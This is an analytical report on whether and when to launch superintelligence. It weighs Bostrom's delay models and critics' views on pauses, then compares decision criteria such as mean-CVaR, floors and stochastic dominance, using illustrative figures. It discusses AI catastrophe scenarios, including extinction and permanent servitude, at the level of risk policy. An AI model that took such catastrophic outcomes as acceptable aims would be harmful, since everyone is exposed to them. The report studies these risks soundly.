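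In the more detailed models, the timing of the pause matters as much as its length. Researchers can study a finished system directly, so safety should improve fastest in the first weeks and months after it exists. The best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then delay deployment for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better to launch after good results and wait after bad ones than to fix a date in advance. Cheap anti-ageing medicine from another source would justify a longer wait, because people could survive the delay. Giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

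The timing model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Most deaths among people now alive lie decades ahead. With a rate of 0.8% before the launch, the delay given by the formula for the 50% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 9.4 to about 20 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The corrected model still supports launching eventually, but gives much less reason to hurry.

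### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, so his calculations cover only people who are already alive. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might be born, for later work. He also sets aside stranger considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and says the models alone do not support any particular policy.

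These caveats don't satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he calls the restriction a deniability clause, because if anyone attacks the conclusion as reckless, its author can answer that he only worked out what one view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

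The restriction does much of the work. Suppose that extinction, besides ending the lives of those now alive, costs as much as another 14,000 years per living person because no future generations follow. The launch is then worthwhile only if

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 14,000 > 40

and the cutoff falls from 97% to about 9%. The figure of 14,000 is purely illustrative, and the sum ignores any benefit of AI to later generations. But nothing in the life-year model says what the number should be, and the verdict depends on it more than on the discount rate or the curve of diminishing returns.

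Häggström also objects that the paper measures well-being when it should measure what people want. He suspects that most people would react with disbelief to an offer of a thousand years of life at a 20% or even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Bostrom argues that people's wishes for others roughly cancel out, since old and young people care about each other. But this argument covers only relatives and friends who are already alive. A person alive today may also want humanity to continue after her death, and even an analysis confined to existing people should arguably count that preference.

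He has replied to such objections that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible overall view and so deserves to be worked out. He has also noted that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That seems true, but giving future people little weight is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. In the sum above, even a modest weight on humanity's survival changes the answer.

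No calculation of benefits can settle the further question of consent. The heart patient decides about his own operation, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Other critics say that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Leaving them out greatly affects a tail measure. At p = 2%, if half of the catastrophes in the running example were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the expected value would fall from +47 to +38, and CVaR from −10 to −190.

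### Never and later

Much of the argument about AI treats refusal and delay as if they were the same choice. Suppose that developing AI now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that waiting cuts this to 2% but lowers the value of success from +50 to +45, because some people miss the benefits. Developing now has a mean of +35 and a CVaR of −100. Developing later has a mean of

0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 45 = +42.1

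and a CVaR of

(2 × (−100) + 3 × 45) / 5 = −13

Delay does better on both expected value and tail risk. People who maximise expected value and people who care only about the tail should therefore both prefer it, and nobody needs to decide how much weight the tail deserves.

Lukas Gloor makes this point in *AI pause can be the best course of action*. He complains that much of the debate is about whether the risk of ruin is really high, when people should also ask whether going ahead without a pause is the best way to enter the transition to advanced AI. He puts the risk at 70% but thinks a pause could be right even at 5%. The example supports this. If waiting cut a 5% risk to 1% and again reduced the benefit by 5 units, the mean would rise from +42.5 to +43.6 and CVaR from −100 to +16.

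The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also argues for delaying advanced AI rather than never building it. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if development continues at full speed, and wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) are ready. In the running example, a 50% chance gives immediate development an expected value of −25, so even someone who gives the tail no extra weight should refuse to develop AI now.

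Christiano's worry about security is also an argument against the late pause that Bostrom recommends. He thinks that if a company builds a very powerful system and then holds it back, there is a good chance that someone will steal it or that it will leak. The finished system is most worth stealing just when researchers could learn the most from it. A late pause therefore requires strong security before the system exists, and Christiano thinks the leading laboratories don't have it.

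Delay keeps its advantage only if waiting is fairly safe. In the example with the 10% risk, delay no longer has the better mean if waiting adds more than about a 5% chance of catastrophe from theft, war or anything else. It no longer has the better CVaR once waiting adds about 3%, because the total chance of catastrophe under delay then reaches 5% and both options have a CVaR of −100.

### Whether a pause would become permanent

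Delay can also turn into never. Suppose there is some chance that AI development, once stopped, doesn't restart, and that a world without AI is worth 0. The illustrative figures become:

| | Expected value | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | +35 | −100 |
| Develop later, certain to restart | +42.1 | −13 |
| Develop later, 10% chance of never | +37.9 | −36 |
| Develop later, 30% chance of never | +29.5 | −28 |
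| Never develop | 0 | 0 |

Delay has the better mean until the chance of permanent loss reaches about 17%, and it always has the better tail. CVaR improves between the third and fourth rows, as permanent loss becomes more likely, because a world without AI can't suffer an AI catastrophe. Someone who follows the tail-only rule therefore has no reason to care whether the pause ends, which matters only to people who give the benefits some weight.

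Two essays on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, took opposite sides in November 2026. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, and that the risk of development not restarting for an extremely long time is low. She compares people who fear such a long pause to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and she sees no reason to trust the present generation with the decision more than later ones.

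In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) contends that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. In wolajacy's view, AI advances through the steady improvement of computer chips and a surge of investment. The surge depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared. A pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest, and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

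That mechanism explains a slow restart better than a permanent stop. If chips keep improving, the investment needed to reach any given level of AI keeps falling, and eventually a modest budget is enough. Funding for AI has collapsed before and come back. An AI winter would still cause a long delay, perhaps of decades, which in the example lowers the value of eventual success below +45. If the delay lowered it to +37, the two options would have about the same mean.

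Laws and habits could make a pause in AI development permanent even where money could not. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an earlier essay, cites the bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of embryos, which governments may never lift. Bostrom adds that procrastination could also prolong a pause, because each time the launch date arrives, those in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but thinks it is more likely under a single dominant power or an international body that controls the timing. A pause by a leading company is the least likely to become permanent, because the company must resume when a rival catches up, but such leads now last only a few months. A tightly enforced global ban would stop development everywhere.

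This creates a trade-off, since the pause that best stops others from racing ahead is also the hardest to end. But cloning may be a poor guide to how hard ending an AI pause would be. Few people or states lose much by forgoing cloned children, while every government would know what military and economic power it was giving up by forgoing AI. This difference supports Grace's view that someone would restart AI development, and it suggests that a universal ban would be hard to obtain in the first place.

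Neither essay gives a probability of permanent loss, and reasonable people could put it above or below 17%. That threshold depends on how much delay reduces the risk. If waiting cut the risk from 10% to only 8%, the mean for delay would be +33.4 even with no chance of permanent loss, which is worse than developing now.

If AI development is delayed, some people will die before they can benefit from it. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development mainly because it would bring the billions of people alive today quicker medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. A ten-year delay would lower the average benefit slightly, but someone who dies in the ninth year would lose all of it.

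### Whose worst outcomes?

In one prospect, it is certain that 10% of people will die, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. In another, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that nobody does. If everyone dying is valued at −100 and each life counts equally, both prospects have an expected value of −10. Each person faces a 10% chance of death in both, so the tail of each person's own outcomes is also the same.

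For society as a whole, the two prospects have very different tails. The first is worth −10 whatever happens, so its CVaR is −10. The worst 5% of outcomes in the second are all extinction, so its CVaR is −100. Individual risks don't determine the social tail, because it depends on whether the deaths happen together.

Ordinary mortality resembles the first prospect, and an AI catastrophe resembles the second. The analogy with surgery therefore fails, because a hospital that performs the same operation on thousands of patients loses some and saves the rest, while superintelligence would be one operation on all patients at once.

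The difference appears when a tail measure replaces the average in Bostrom's figures. His timing model gives each person a constant risk of death, with an average of 40 years left, or 1,400 after a successful launch. The table shows the average number of years left in the worst 5% of cases, first for one person and then for the population average. The calculation is illustrative. It treats ordinary deaths as independent, which makes the average across billions of people practically certain.

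| Years left in the worst 5% of cases | Without AI | AI, 2% chance of catastrophe | AI, 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Average across the population | 40 | 840 | 0 |

At a 2% risk, AI improves both tails. At 10% it worsens both, but the population's much more. A person's worst cases already involve death within about a year, so launching AI takes away only that year, while the population loses all 40 years. The highest risk that a tail-only rule would accept is similar for both, about 4.2% for the person and 4.9% for the population. Both are far below the 97% that a rule based only on life expectancy would accept.

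Society may nevertheless be wrong to treat the shared risk as worse. The shared risk carries a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that nobody does, and it distributes the danger equally. In the other prospect, about 800 million people certainly die. A government that always preferred the smaller social tail loss would accept those deaths. It would even accept 900 million, because a CVaR of about −11 is still far better than −100, although the expected number of deaths would then be higher than under the shared risk.

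The best reason to fear extinction more than the same expected number of separate deaths is that separate deaths leave survivors who can rebuild and have children. This is a claim about value, so it can be included directly in the expected value. If extinction were valued at −1,000 because it also ends every future generation, the expected value would be −10 for the first prospect and −100 for the second, and someone who cared only about averages would also choose the first. A decision-maker who has already counted the loss of future generations this way needs a separate reason for the extra caution that a tail measure adds.

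## Ways of combining the expected outcome with a tail measure

A decision-maker who wants more caution than expected value provides, but still wants the benefits of AI to count, needs a criterion that uses both the mean and the tail. Several such criteria exist, and they can lead to different judgments of the same path. Depending on the criterion, the decision-maker may have to supply a weight, a minimum or an order of priority.

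### The weighted sum

The mean-CVaR objective is a weighted average:

(1 − λ) × expected value + λ × CVaR

The weight λ is the share given to the tail. At λ = 0 only the expected value counts, and at λ = 1 the objective is the tail-only rule. Choosing λ also sets how much expected value the chooser would give up to raise CVaR by one unit. This amount is λ / (1 − λ), which is 1/3 at λ = 0.25, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 9 at λ = 0.9.

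In the running example, the path with a 10% chance of catastrophe has a mean of +35 and a CVaR of −100, so its score is 35 − 135λ. This is 0 or higher for any λ up to 35/135, or about 0.259. The path with a 2% chance scores 47 − 57λ, which stays at 0 or higher for any λ up to about 0.825. All figures from the example are illustrative.

A value of λ means little without the tail level α. If the tail were the worst 20% of outcomes instead of 5%, the 10% path would have a CVaR of −25 and would pass for any λ up to 0.583. Software for this kind of problem has separate settings for the two. GAMSPy's *Risk Aversion (CVaR)*, a page from an optimisation package's manual, gives a practice problem in which the tail is the costliest 25% of cases. The lower bound on the objective is 112 with no weight on the tail, 399 with a weight of 0.5 and 917 with a weight of 1. These are bounds on different objectives,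 each more pessimistic than the last, so the increase doesn't mean that costs have risen eightfold. For the same reason, two paths' scores can be compared only if they use the same λ.

### The effective probability

When a path has only two outcomes, the weighted sum has a simple interpretation. The expected value uses the real probability of catastrophe, p, and CVaR in effect uses p/α, capped at 1. Averaging these with the weights 1 − λ and λ gives the effective probability:

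w(p) = (1 − λ) × p + λ × min(p/α, 1)

With a catastrophe worth −L and a success worth +bL, the mean-CVaR objective equals

−w(p) × L + (1 − w(p)) × bL

This is the expected value for someone who believes that the chance of catastrophe is w(p). The path therefore passes if

w(p) ≤ b / (1 + b)

which is the test for expected value with w(p) in place of p. In the example, b is 0.5 and the limit is 33.3%. At λ = 0.25, a 10% chance of catastrophe has an effective probability of 0.075 + 0.25 = 32.5% and just passes. At λ = 0.3 it has one of 37% and fails.

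*Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* (Boonen, Li and Quan, 2025) uses the same reweighting to describe a farmer who fears a bad harvest, and calculates how much weight it gives to different parts of the risk. In this report's notation, each percentage point of risk below the tail level α counts 1 − λ + λ/α times, and each point above it counts 1 − λ times. At λ = 0.25 and α = 5%, those multipliers are 5.75 and 0.75. Rank-dependent theories of rational choice allow reweightings of this general kind. The paper also finds that a monopoly insurer charges and earns more when the farmer puts more weight on the tail.

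The table shows the cutoff probability, the highest chance of catastrophe that the objective accepts, for two sizes of success.

| Weight on the tail (λ) | Cutoff if success is worth +50 | Cutoff if success is worth +500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| 0.25 | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 4.2% |

With a success of +50, the cutoff drops from 33% to 5% by the time λ reaches 0.3, and further increases in λ lower it by only a few percentage points. With a success of +500, the cutoff falls later, staying above 33% until λ passes 0.75. Two people who disagree about λ may therefore agree about AI, depending on how large they think the benefits are.

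The weighted sum also fixes the worst defects of the tail-only rule. Under that rule, a path with a 4.9% chance of catastrophe needed a success worth +4,900, and at 5% no success was enough. With λ = 0.5, the success must be worth +106 at a 4.9% chance, +111 at 5% and +122 at 10%, so the verdict no longer flips at an arbitrary line. Whenever λ is below 1, a large enough finite benefit justifies any risk short of certainty. Whether that is a merit depends on one's view of extinction.

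The weighted sum also gives credit for safety work that lowers the risk but leaves it above the tail level. For example, cutting the risk from 90% to 10% while making every outcome one unit worse raises the score for any λ below 0.992, though the tail-only rule rejects it. The weighted sum still undervalues such work, because each percentage point of risk removed above the tail level counts only 1 − λ times as much as it would under the expected outcome alone.

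The tail-only rule also rejected the path with a 10% chance of a harmless disappointment. That path has a mean of +44.85 and a CVaR of −2, so it passes the mean-CVaR test for any λ up to 0.957. The formula for w(p) doesn't cover a path with three outcomes, but the same two multipliers apply, the larger to probability inside the worst 5% and the smaller to the rest.

### Floors

Many decision-makers find it easier to name a result they could not tolerate than to state a trade-off rate between the mean and the tail. They can set a minimum CVaR and choose the option with the highest mean among those that meet it. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) does this for an investor who limits the average severity of the worst final losses. Lelong, Maume-Deschamps and Thevenot (2026), in *Multi periods mean-DCVaR optimization*, prefer an explicit limit partly because insurer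 solvency rules already take a similar form.

With a CVaR floor of −50, the example path is acceptable at p = 2%, where its CVaR is −10, but not at p = 10%; the cutoff is p = 3.3%. Among paths above the floor, CVaR doesn't affect the ranking, so a path with a CVaR of −49 and a mean of +48 ranks above one with a CVaR of +20 and a mean of +47.

For AI, a floor has the same problem of an arbitrary line. Any floor above −100 rules out every path with a risk of 5% or more, however large the benefits, and a floor of −100 or lower rules out nothing.

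There may also be no option that meets the floor, as happened with the risky status quo. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* avoids this problem by assuming that at least one strategy satisfies the limit. An investor can usually satisfy it by holding cash, but a government has no equivalent safe option if the world is dangerous with or without AI.

We can also reverse the roles by setting a floor on the mean and choosing the option with the best CVaR among those that meet it. *Bayesian Optimization for CVaR-based portfolio optimization* (2025) sets up the investor's problem this way, much as Markowitz did with variance. This suits a pension fund that must earn a certain return to pay its pensioners. In the AI example, any floor above 0 rules out never developing AI before the tail is considered. If the only alternative were the path with a 10% risk, society would have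 to take it under a floor of +30. Someone who sets such a floor has already decided the main question of whether to develop AI, and the tail can only influence how it is developed.

### Orders of priority and ratios

A lexical order ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. The planning algorithm of Rigter and colleagues, for example, ranks by CVaR and breaks ties by the mean. The decision-maker doesn't have to choose a weight, but no gain in the mean can make up for even the smallest loss in the tail. With a finite list of options, maximizing the weighted sum selects the same option when λ is close enough to 1. In the comparison between the 90% and 10% paths above, λ must be above 0.992.

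Floors and priorities combine well. A decision-maker could discard the options whose CVaR is below a floor and then choose the remaining option with the highest mean. If no option meets the floor, a floor alone gives no way to choose, but the decision-maker could fall back on the option with the best CVaR.

Investors also use ratios of reward to risk. The best known is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the expected return above a safe baseline by the standard deviation. For a ratio that uses a tail measure instead, Sarykalin and colleagues recommend dividing by the CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus CVaR, rather than by CVaR itself, because CVaR can be positive or negative. In the example, dividing by CVaR with its sign changed gives a ratio of about 47 for a path with a 1.7% chance of catastrophe. Cutting that chance to 1% turns CVaR positive, and the ratio drops to about −2.4 even though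 the path is safer.

With the CVaR deviation as the divisor, the 10% path has a ratio of 35/135 and the 2% path one of 47/57. These are 0.259 and 0.825, the same as the largest weights at which the weighted sum accepts the paths. This is no coincidence, since the score can be written as

mean − λ × (mean − CVaR)

which is 0 or higher exactly when λ is no larger than the ratio. Ranking AI paths by this ratio therefore amounts to asking which of them the most cautious person could still accept. But the ratio is the same for a project and for another with every gain and loss ten times as large, so it gives no guidance on how much to put at stake.

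### The efficient frontier

Before choosing between these forms, the decision-maker can remove the options that nobody who cares about the mean and the tail would choose. These are the options for which some other option is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining options form the efficient frontier. Suppose the options are developing AI now (mean +35, tail −100), later (mean +42.1, tail −13) or never (0 on both). Developing it now is off the frontier because developing it later is better on both measures. The decision-maker must still choose between later, which has the better mean, and never, which has the better tail.

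Analysts often trace the frontier by solving the weighted problem many times with different weights. *Monotone 2D Integration Scheme for Mean-CVaR Optimization via Fourier-Trained Transition Kernels* (2026) does this for an investor, with a 5% tail and weights on CVaR from 0.01 to 1,000. As the weight rises, the worst results improve and expected wealth falls.

Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, developed methods for maximising expected returns under CVaR limits and tested them on a portfolio of S&P 100 stocks. They also identified conditions under which the weighted sum, the floor on CVaR and the floor on the mean produce the same frontier. As Lelong and colleagues restate the theorem, the set of options must be convex, meaning that any blend of two available options is also available. The blend's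 mean and tail results must each be at least as good as the corresponding weighted average of the two options' results. Some option must also exceed each floor, not just meet it. Feng later showed, in a University of Waterloo thesis, that a Sharpe-type ratio leads to the same frontier for a wider class of risk measures.

An AI example that meets these conditions needs a project of adjustable size. Suppose society can deploy a system at any scale x between 0 and 1. The chance of catastrophe is 10% at every scale above 0, the damage is 100x, and a success is worth 50√x because the most valuable uses come first. Then

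mean = 45√x − 10x

CVaR = −100x

Three ways of combining the mean with CVaR give the same scale here. Maximizing the mean while keeping CVaR at or above −36 gives a scale of 0.36 and a mean of +23.4. Maximizing CVaR while keeping the mean at or above +23.4 gives the same scale, as does maximizing the weighted sum with λ = 0.216.

That λ comes from how much expected value is lost by tightening the floor. At a scale of 0.36, tightening it by one unit lowers the expected value by about 0.275 units, and λ / (1 − λ) equals 0.275 when λ is 0.216. A stricter floor of −9 reduces the scale to 0.09 and the expected value to +12.6. Tightening the floor by another unit then lowers the expected value by 0.65, which corresponds to a λ of 0.394. Anyone who sets a floor has thus implicitly chosen a λ, and can check whether they would knowingly accept the tradeoff it implies.

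### When the options can't be divided

A shareholder can sell half her shares, but nobody can build half a superintelligence and expect half the catastrophe. If the choices are few and indivisible, the forms can part ways. Suppose that society has three options:

- It never develops AI, which gives a mean and a CVaR of 0.
- It runs a restricted programme with a 2% chance of catastrophe, a 28% chance of achieving nothing and a 70% chance of a success worth +20. The mean is +12 and CVaR is −40.
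- It takes the full path with a 10% chance of catastrophe, which has a mean of +35 and a CVaR of −100.

All three are on the efficient frontier, because each option with a higher mean has a worse tail. If CVaR must be at least −50, society chooses the restricted programme. But no value of λ leads to that choice, as these scores illustrate.

| Weight on the tail (λ) | Never | Restricted programme | Full path |
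|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | +1.6 | +8.0 |
| 0.24 | 0 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −3.6 | −5.5 |

The restricted programme is not the best option at any λ, because it beats never developing AI only if λ is below 0.231 and beats the full path only if λ is above 0.277. The full path is best for every λ below 0.259, and never developing AI is best for every λ above it. On a graph with CVaR on the horizontal axis and the mean on the vertical axis, the restricted programme lies below the straight line between the other two options. At the programme's CVaR of −40, the line is at a mean of +14, so the programme would need a mean above +14 to be the best option for some λ.

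A lottery doesn't fill the gap. If society took the full path with 40% probability and otherwise did nothing, the mean would be +14, but CVaR would be −80, because the lottery's 4% chance of catastrophe makes up four fifths of the tail. A lottery leads to one policy in full, so a gain on one can't offset a loss on the other, as it can when two investments are blended.

The gap is a reason to be careful with the weighted sum, but it isn't obviously a defect. Moving from no AI to the restricted programme raises the mean by 12 units and worsens CVaR by 40, a gain of 0.30 per unit of CVaR. Moving on to the full path raises the mean by another 23 and worsens CVaR by another 60, a gain of 0.38 per unit. Someone who weighs CVaR against the mean at a constant rate and accepts the first move must therefore accept the second, which gains more per unit. A person who stops at the restricted programme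 must require a larger gain in the mean for each unit of tail loss as the tail gets worse. That seems a reasonable attitude to catastrophe, but a single λ can't express it. A floor expresses it crudely, by giving no weight to tail losses down to −50 and ruling out anything worse.

A practical response is to find the whole frontier before choosing any weight. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025), on retirement savings, defines the efficient points separately from the points that weighting selects. *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019) develops a method for discrete choices made in several stages. The method can handle limits on CVaR and list every strategy that no other strategy beats on all the objectives. Governments are likely to face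 a handful of AI policies rather than a continuous range, so they could compare the full list.

Having few options also means that λ can be chosen less precisely. *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018) reports an interval of weights instead of a single one wherever the frontier has a corner, because every weight in the interval selects the same portfolio. With the three AI options, the exact value of λ matters only near 0.259. A person unsure whether to use 0.3 or 0.8 doesn't have to decide, since both lead to no AI.

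### Second-order stochastic dominance

A sensible criterion shouldn't rank one path below another if it turns out at least as well in every circumstance. A stronger requirement is that the criterion shouldn't rank a path below one that it dominates in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance, meaning that everyone who likes more and dislikes risk would prefer it. This covers outright improvements and also cases in which two paths have the same mean but one is less spread out.

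In *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that this relation can be checked with tail averages. Option X dominates option Y if its CVaR is at least as high at every tail level from 0 to 100%, and higher at one or more. CVaR at 100% is the mean, so if X dominates Y, it can't have a lower mean or a lower CVaR at 5%, and therefore can't have a lower mean-CVaR score for any λ from 0 to 1. The floors and both lexical orders can't favor Y over X either, because X does at least as well on both measures and so meets any floor that Y meets.

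A policy can have both the better mean and the better CVaR and still not dominate the other. Suppose one policy has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, another has a 5% chance of a setback worth −4, and both are otherwise worth 0. The first has the better mean (−0.1 against −0.2) and the better CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes (−2 against −4). *Bayesian Optimization for CVaR-based portfolio optimization* wrongly calls an option with these two advantages "universally more favourable". In the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the first policy averages −100 and the second −4, so someone who fears extinction far more than setbacks could reasonably choose the second. Ogryczak and Ruszczynski (1997) acknowledge in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models* that mean-risk methods make trade-offs easy to see but can't represent all risk-averse preferences. Setting floors at several tail levels,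 which the methods of Krokhmal and colleagues allow, partly addresses this.

The weighted sum can also miss differences outside the tail. If the success of +50 on the path with a 10% chance of catastrophe is replaced with an even chance of +10 or +90, the mean is still +35 and CVaR is still −100. The score is therefore the same for any λ, though every risk-averse person prefers the original path. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that when several options tie for the best score, at least one of them is not dominated, provided that λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the set of options is convex, closed and bounded. The others may be dominated, so a decision-maker has to compare tied options in more detail.

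### Criteria that punish improvements

Some natural-looking ways of penalising risk fail even the modest requirement. The score can be written, as above, as the mean minus λ times the CVaR deviation. It may seem that a very cautious person could raise the multiplier to 2. For the path with p = 10%, this gives

35 − 2 × 135 = −235

If the value of success rises from +50 to +60 and nothing else changes, the mean becomes +44 and the deviation 144, so the score falls to −244. The criterion ranks the path lower even though nobody is worse off in any outcome. This happens because the mean minus twice the deviation equals 2 × CVaR minus the mean, so raising the mean while CVaR stays the same lowers the score. Lelong and colleagues note that the deviation form matches mean-CVaR only while the multiplier is below 1. At exactly 1 it is the tail-only rule, and above 1 it penalizes expected benefits.

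Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, establish the general limit on the penalty for deviation. They first scale a measure of deviation so that it can equal, but never exceed, the distance between the mean and the worst outcome. They then subtract a penalty based on this measure from the mean. Improving an outcome never lowers the result if the penalty grows by at most one unit for each unit of deviation. The CVaR deviation needs no scaling. At p = 10% it is 135, the distance from the mean of +35 to the worst outcome of −100.

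Rescaling the standard deviation cannot make it satisfy this limit, because it can be any number of times larger than the distance from the mean to the worst outcome. At p = 90%, the example path has a mean of −85, which is 15 units above the worst outcome, but a standard deviation of 45. The mean minus one standard deviation is therefore −130, below the worst outcome of −100. Improving the successful outcome from +50 to +60 lowers this value to −132.

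Variance causes larger errors because it grows with the square of the outcomes. Take a path with a 1% chance of catastrophe and subtract 0.2 × variance from the mean:

| Value of success | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | +48.5 | 223 | +4 |
| +150 | +147.5 | 619 | +24 |
| +500 | +494 | 3,564 | −219 |

The score rises until success is worth +150 and then declines. A decision-maker who used it would develop AI if success were worth +50 but refuse if it were worth +500, with the same catastrophe at the same probability. They could even raise the path's score by arranging to throw away most of the benefits. A smaller multiplier moves the peak to a higher value but doesn't remove it. A score that falls as benefits grow is particularly bad for judging AI, because people hope for benefits far larger than any in the historical record.

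The multiplier on variance also depends on the unit of value. If every outcome in the first row were ten times as large, the mean would be +485 and the penalty 4,455, so the verdict would change from acceptance to refusal. Mean-CVaR doesn't have this problem because both of its parts grow in the same proportion.

People who want to penalise variability can count only the deviations below the mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński showed earlier that subtracting a multiple of the average shortfall below the mean respects stochastic dominance if the multiplier is at most 1. At p = 10% the average shortfall is 13.5, so the path scores +21.5 with a multiplier of 1, and no multiplier within the limit would make someone refuse it. This approach is much less cautious than CVaR.

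Even the recommended ratio can fall when a path improves, if CVaR is above the baseline. At p = 1%, the example path has a mean of +48.5, a CVaR of +20 and a ratio of 1.70. If half of the successes became worth +200, the mean would rise to +122.75 and CVaR would stay at +20, but the ratio would drop to 1.19. A path with a ratio above 1 passes at every λ, so a decision-maker should accept both versions and compare them by another criterion.

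These failures also matter outside finance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies stochastic dominance and mean-risk models to comparisons between language models, and describes the use of the mean with the standard deviation as ubiquitous in machine learning. If evaluators subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score, a model can drop in the ranking because its best answers have improved.

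## What a weighted tail assumes about rational choice

If one path dominates another, mean-CVaR never ranks the dominant path lower. But it conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which weights each outcome by its probability alone, because mean-CVaR's weights also depend on how the outcome ranks among the others. At λ = 0.9, mean-CVaR multiplies the probability of outcomes in the worst 5% by 18.1 and the probability of all other outcomes by 0.1.

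Economists call such theories rank-dependent. John Quiggin published one in 1982, and in 1987 Menahem Yaari developed a version that transforms the probabilities but leaves the values of the outcomes unchanged. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) classifies CVaR as a rank-dependent evaluation with linear utility, which makes it a case of Yaari's theory. An average of CVaR and the mean is also a case of that theory.

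### Buchak's defence of risk-weighting

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends a rank-dependent theory as an account of how people may rationally choose, and not only of how they do. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes and a probability q of the better one,

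value = worst + r(q) × (best − worst)

If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. The mean-CVaR objective corresponds to

r(q) = (1 − λ)q + λ × max(0, (q − 1 + α)/α)

For the path with a 2% chance of catastrophe, q is 98%. At λ = 0.9, r(q) is 0.098 + 0.54 = 0.638, and the path scores −100 + 0.638 × 150 = −4.3, so a decision-maker with this weight refuses it. (All the figures for the example remain illustrative.) If success came in two sizes, +10 and +90, each with a probability of 49%, the sum would have one more step:

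−100 + r(0.98) × 110 + r(0.49) × 80 = −100 + 70.2 + 3.9 = −25.9

The last 80 units of benefit add only 3.9 because r(0.49) is 0.049. This r rises slowly until q reaches 95% and steeply after that. Buchak calls someone risk-averse if their r is convex, meaning that extra probability of a good outcome is worth more to them the more likely that outcome already is.

Buchak's argument for allowing this begins with two people who both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second $50 less than the first, which is false of Bob. Buchak thinks that reasoning about means and ends depends on three things: how much people value outcomes,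 how likely they think those outcomes are, and how much priority they give a good minimum over the chance of something much better. Expected utility theory allows only one answer to the third, and she sees no reason why rationality should require it.

On her account, r is neither a belief nor a desire. At λ = 0.9, a 2% chance of catastrophe has an effective probability of 36.2%, but the decision-maker still believes that the chance is 2%. This justification differs from treating CVaR as protection against an official estimate that is too low. If λ reflects doubt about the estimate, it should shrink as the evidence improves, whereas if it reflects Bob's kind of caution, it should stay the same even when everybody knows the probability exactly.

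Buchak's theory also gives a principled reason to reject the tail-only rule. Buchak requires r to be strictly increasing, because an improvement in any possible outcome should make a gamble better (Easwaran 2026, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*). At λ = 1, r is zero for every q up to 95%, so many improvements do not make the gamble better. Any λ below 1 meets the requirement.

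But so do countless other functions, and nothing in her theory favours this one. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) offer a reason from finance in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, proving that a risk measure with a certain aversion to portfolio losses concentrated in the same tail event can depend only on the mean and CVaR. This reason suits a regulator who watches many separate positions, but it is less persuasive for a society that is making one decision about AI and has no portfolio to spread.

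### Independence and background risk

Mean-CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options never change which one a person prefers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an asteroid or a war will cause a catastrophe worth −100, whatever society decides about AI. Otherwise, society faces the original choice between no AI, worth 0, and the path with a 2% chance of catastrophe.

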